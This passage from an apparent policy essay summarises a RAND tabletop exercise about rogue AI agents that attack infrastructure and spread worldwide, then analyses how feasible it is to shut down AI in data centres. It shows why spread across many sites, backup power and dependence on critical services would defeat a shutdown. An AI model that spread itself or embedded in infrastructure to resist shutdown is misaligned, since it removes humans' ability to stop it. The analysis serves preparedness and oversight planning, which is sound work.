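RAND has also studied how people might make decisions in such a crisis. In *Infinite Potential*, Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) describe Robot Insurgency, an exercise they ran four times in 2025. Each run lasted two hours and was designed for ten to sixteen people, who played senior officials advising the US president.

In the first half, a huge cyberattack on self-driving cars, drones, robots, and water and power systems kills 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is responsible. A week later in the story, the officials learn that AI agents outside anyone's control carried out the attack. The agents have spread around the world and are taking over factories, and nobody knows what their goals are.

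The participants' first problem was to work out who had attacked. If it was China, they thought the attack would be an act of war and wanted to prepare for further Chinese action, perhaps against Taiwan. If it was terrorists, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If it was a rogue AI, they wanted to work with China immediately to stop it from spreading. The United States could hardly mobilise against China while cooperating closely with it, so a wrong guess could ruin the response.

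Participants found some steps that made sense whoever was responsible, including isolating data centres that the attackers might have compromised and strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure. But they thought the government was poorly prepared to shut down particular machines. Private companies own most of them, many come from abroad, and officials did not know which ones were most at risk. Participants also wanted estimates of the harm their own emergency measures would do.

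Many participants thought present capabilities were insufficient to respond to an attack like this. Some thought an effective response might be nearly impossible if a rogue AI was behind it. Participants wanted faster ways to analyse AI systems, backups for essential services and a detailed plan written before any crisis. They also wanted a private channel to China for this kind of emergency.

The exercise shows how people reason under pressure, but it can't show what would happen in a real takeover. RAND wrote the scenario, including how far the AI had already spread, and this spread was the main reason participants thought they could not stop it. They might have been much more confident if they had been told that the AI was in two buildings. No one tested a real data centre or a real shutdown procedure.

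The results also come from only 50 participants, of whom 17 were current or former government officials and 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. Eleven of the officials took part in the same run, so the other three runs consisted almost entirely of analysts. Vermeer also helped write this report, so it is not fully independent support for the paper on last-resort responses. Even so, the attacker would probably be hard to identify, because investigators often struggle to identify who carried out ordinary cyberattacks.

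### Stopping early

A more hopeful reply to MIRI is that the most capable AI systems run in large data centres, which are few, easy to find and mostly dependent on the grid. CSIS expects some new data centres to be among the largest single users of electricity in the United States. The local power company knows where each one is because it supplies the connection. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) describes shutting down data centres as relatively straightforward technically, provided that the AI is only in data centres.

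Sienicki and Sienicki explain that a simple off switch works only if people recognise the danger in time, can reach the equipment the AI runs on, and can stop it without creating an even greater hazard. An experimental AI in one company's building can meet all these conditions. An AI that has spread across the world's computers is mostly out of reach, and switching off one that runs a hospital or a power grid could itself kill people.

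The number of places matters a great deal. Suppose people have a 99% chance of shutting down the AI at any one site, and that failure at a single site lets it continue. If the chances are independent, the chance of complete success is

- 99% for one site
- 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 90% for ten sites
- 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.004% for a thousand sites

The same arithmetic would make it hard for an AI to eliminate the last isolated communities of people. In practice, the chances of finding each copy would not be independent, since an inspection method that missed one copy might miss many others. But a late shutdown would still be far harder than an early one, even if people were equally good at each step.

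An early shutdown is also much cheaper, so it can be worth doing on weaker evidence. If an AI has a probability *p* of causing damage *L*, and a shutdown costing *C* would prevent it, then the shutdown is worthwhile when

*p* × *L* > *C*

Suppose a catastrophe would cost $1 trillion. If stopping one data centre for a day costs $10 million, it is worth doing when the chance of catastrophe is above one in 100,000. If shutting down the internet costs $50 billion, the chance has to be above one in 20. People only need to agree that an AI might be dangerous to justify the local shutdown. This partly answers MIRI's point about timing.

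The answer is only partial because the company would bear most of the losses from a false alarm, while everyone would share the benefit of a correct one. A company racing its competitors might therefore wait for stronger evidence than the public would want. A government could overrule the company, but the essay's author notes that it is unclear what would happen if a president ordered every AI company to shut down tomorrow. The order would be easier to carry out if the law already specified who could give it and what evidence they needed.

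Data centres are also less dependent on the grid than the hopeful reply suggests. Most have backup generators, and some have their own power stations, so authorities would usually need the owner's cooperation or physical access to the site to shut one down. Still, some owners are learning to reduce their electricity use on request, because this can get them connected to the grid sooner. CSIS reports that EPRI is testing this with companies at three sites. The tests let operators practise powering down part of a data centre safely, although operators sometimes just move the work to another data centre.

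Shutting down an AI works best before other services depend on it, so it is harder once people have put the AI in charge of infrastructure. The data centre may be easy to find, but the AI can be switched off safely only if the grid can run without it. Utilities could test this by running their control rooms without AI for a day every few months, and New York's regulator could ask for the results in the twice-yearly reports.
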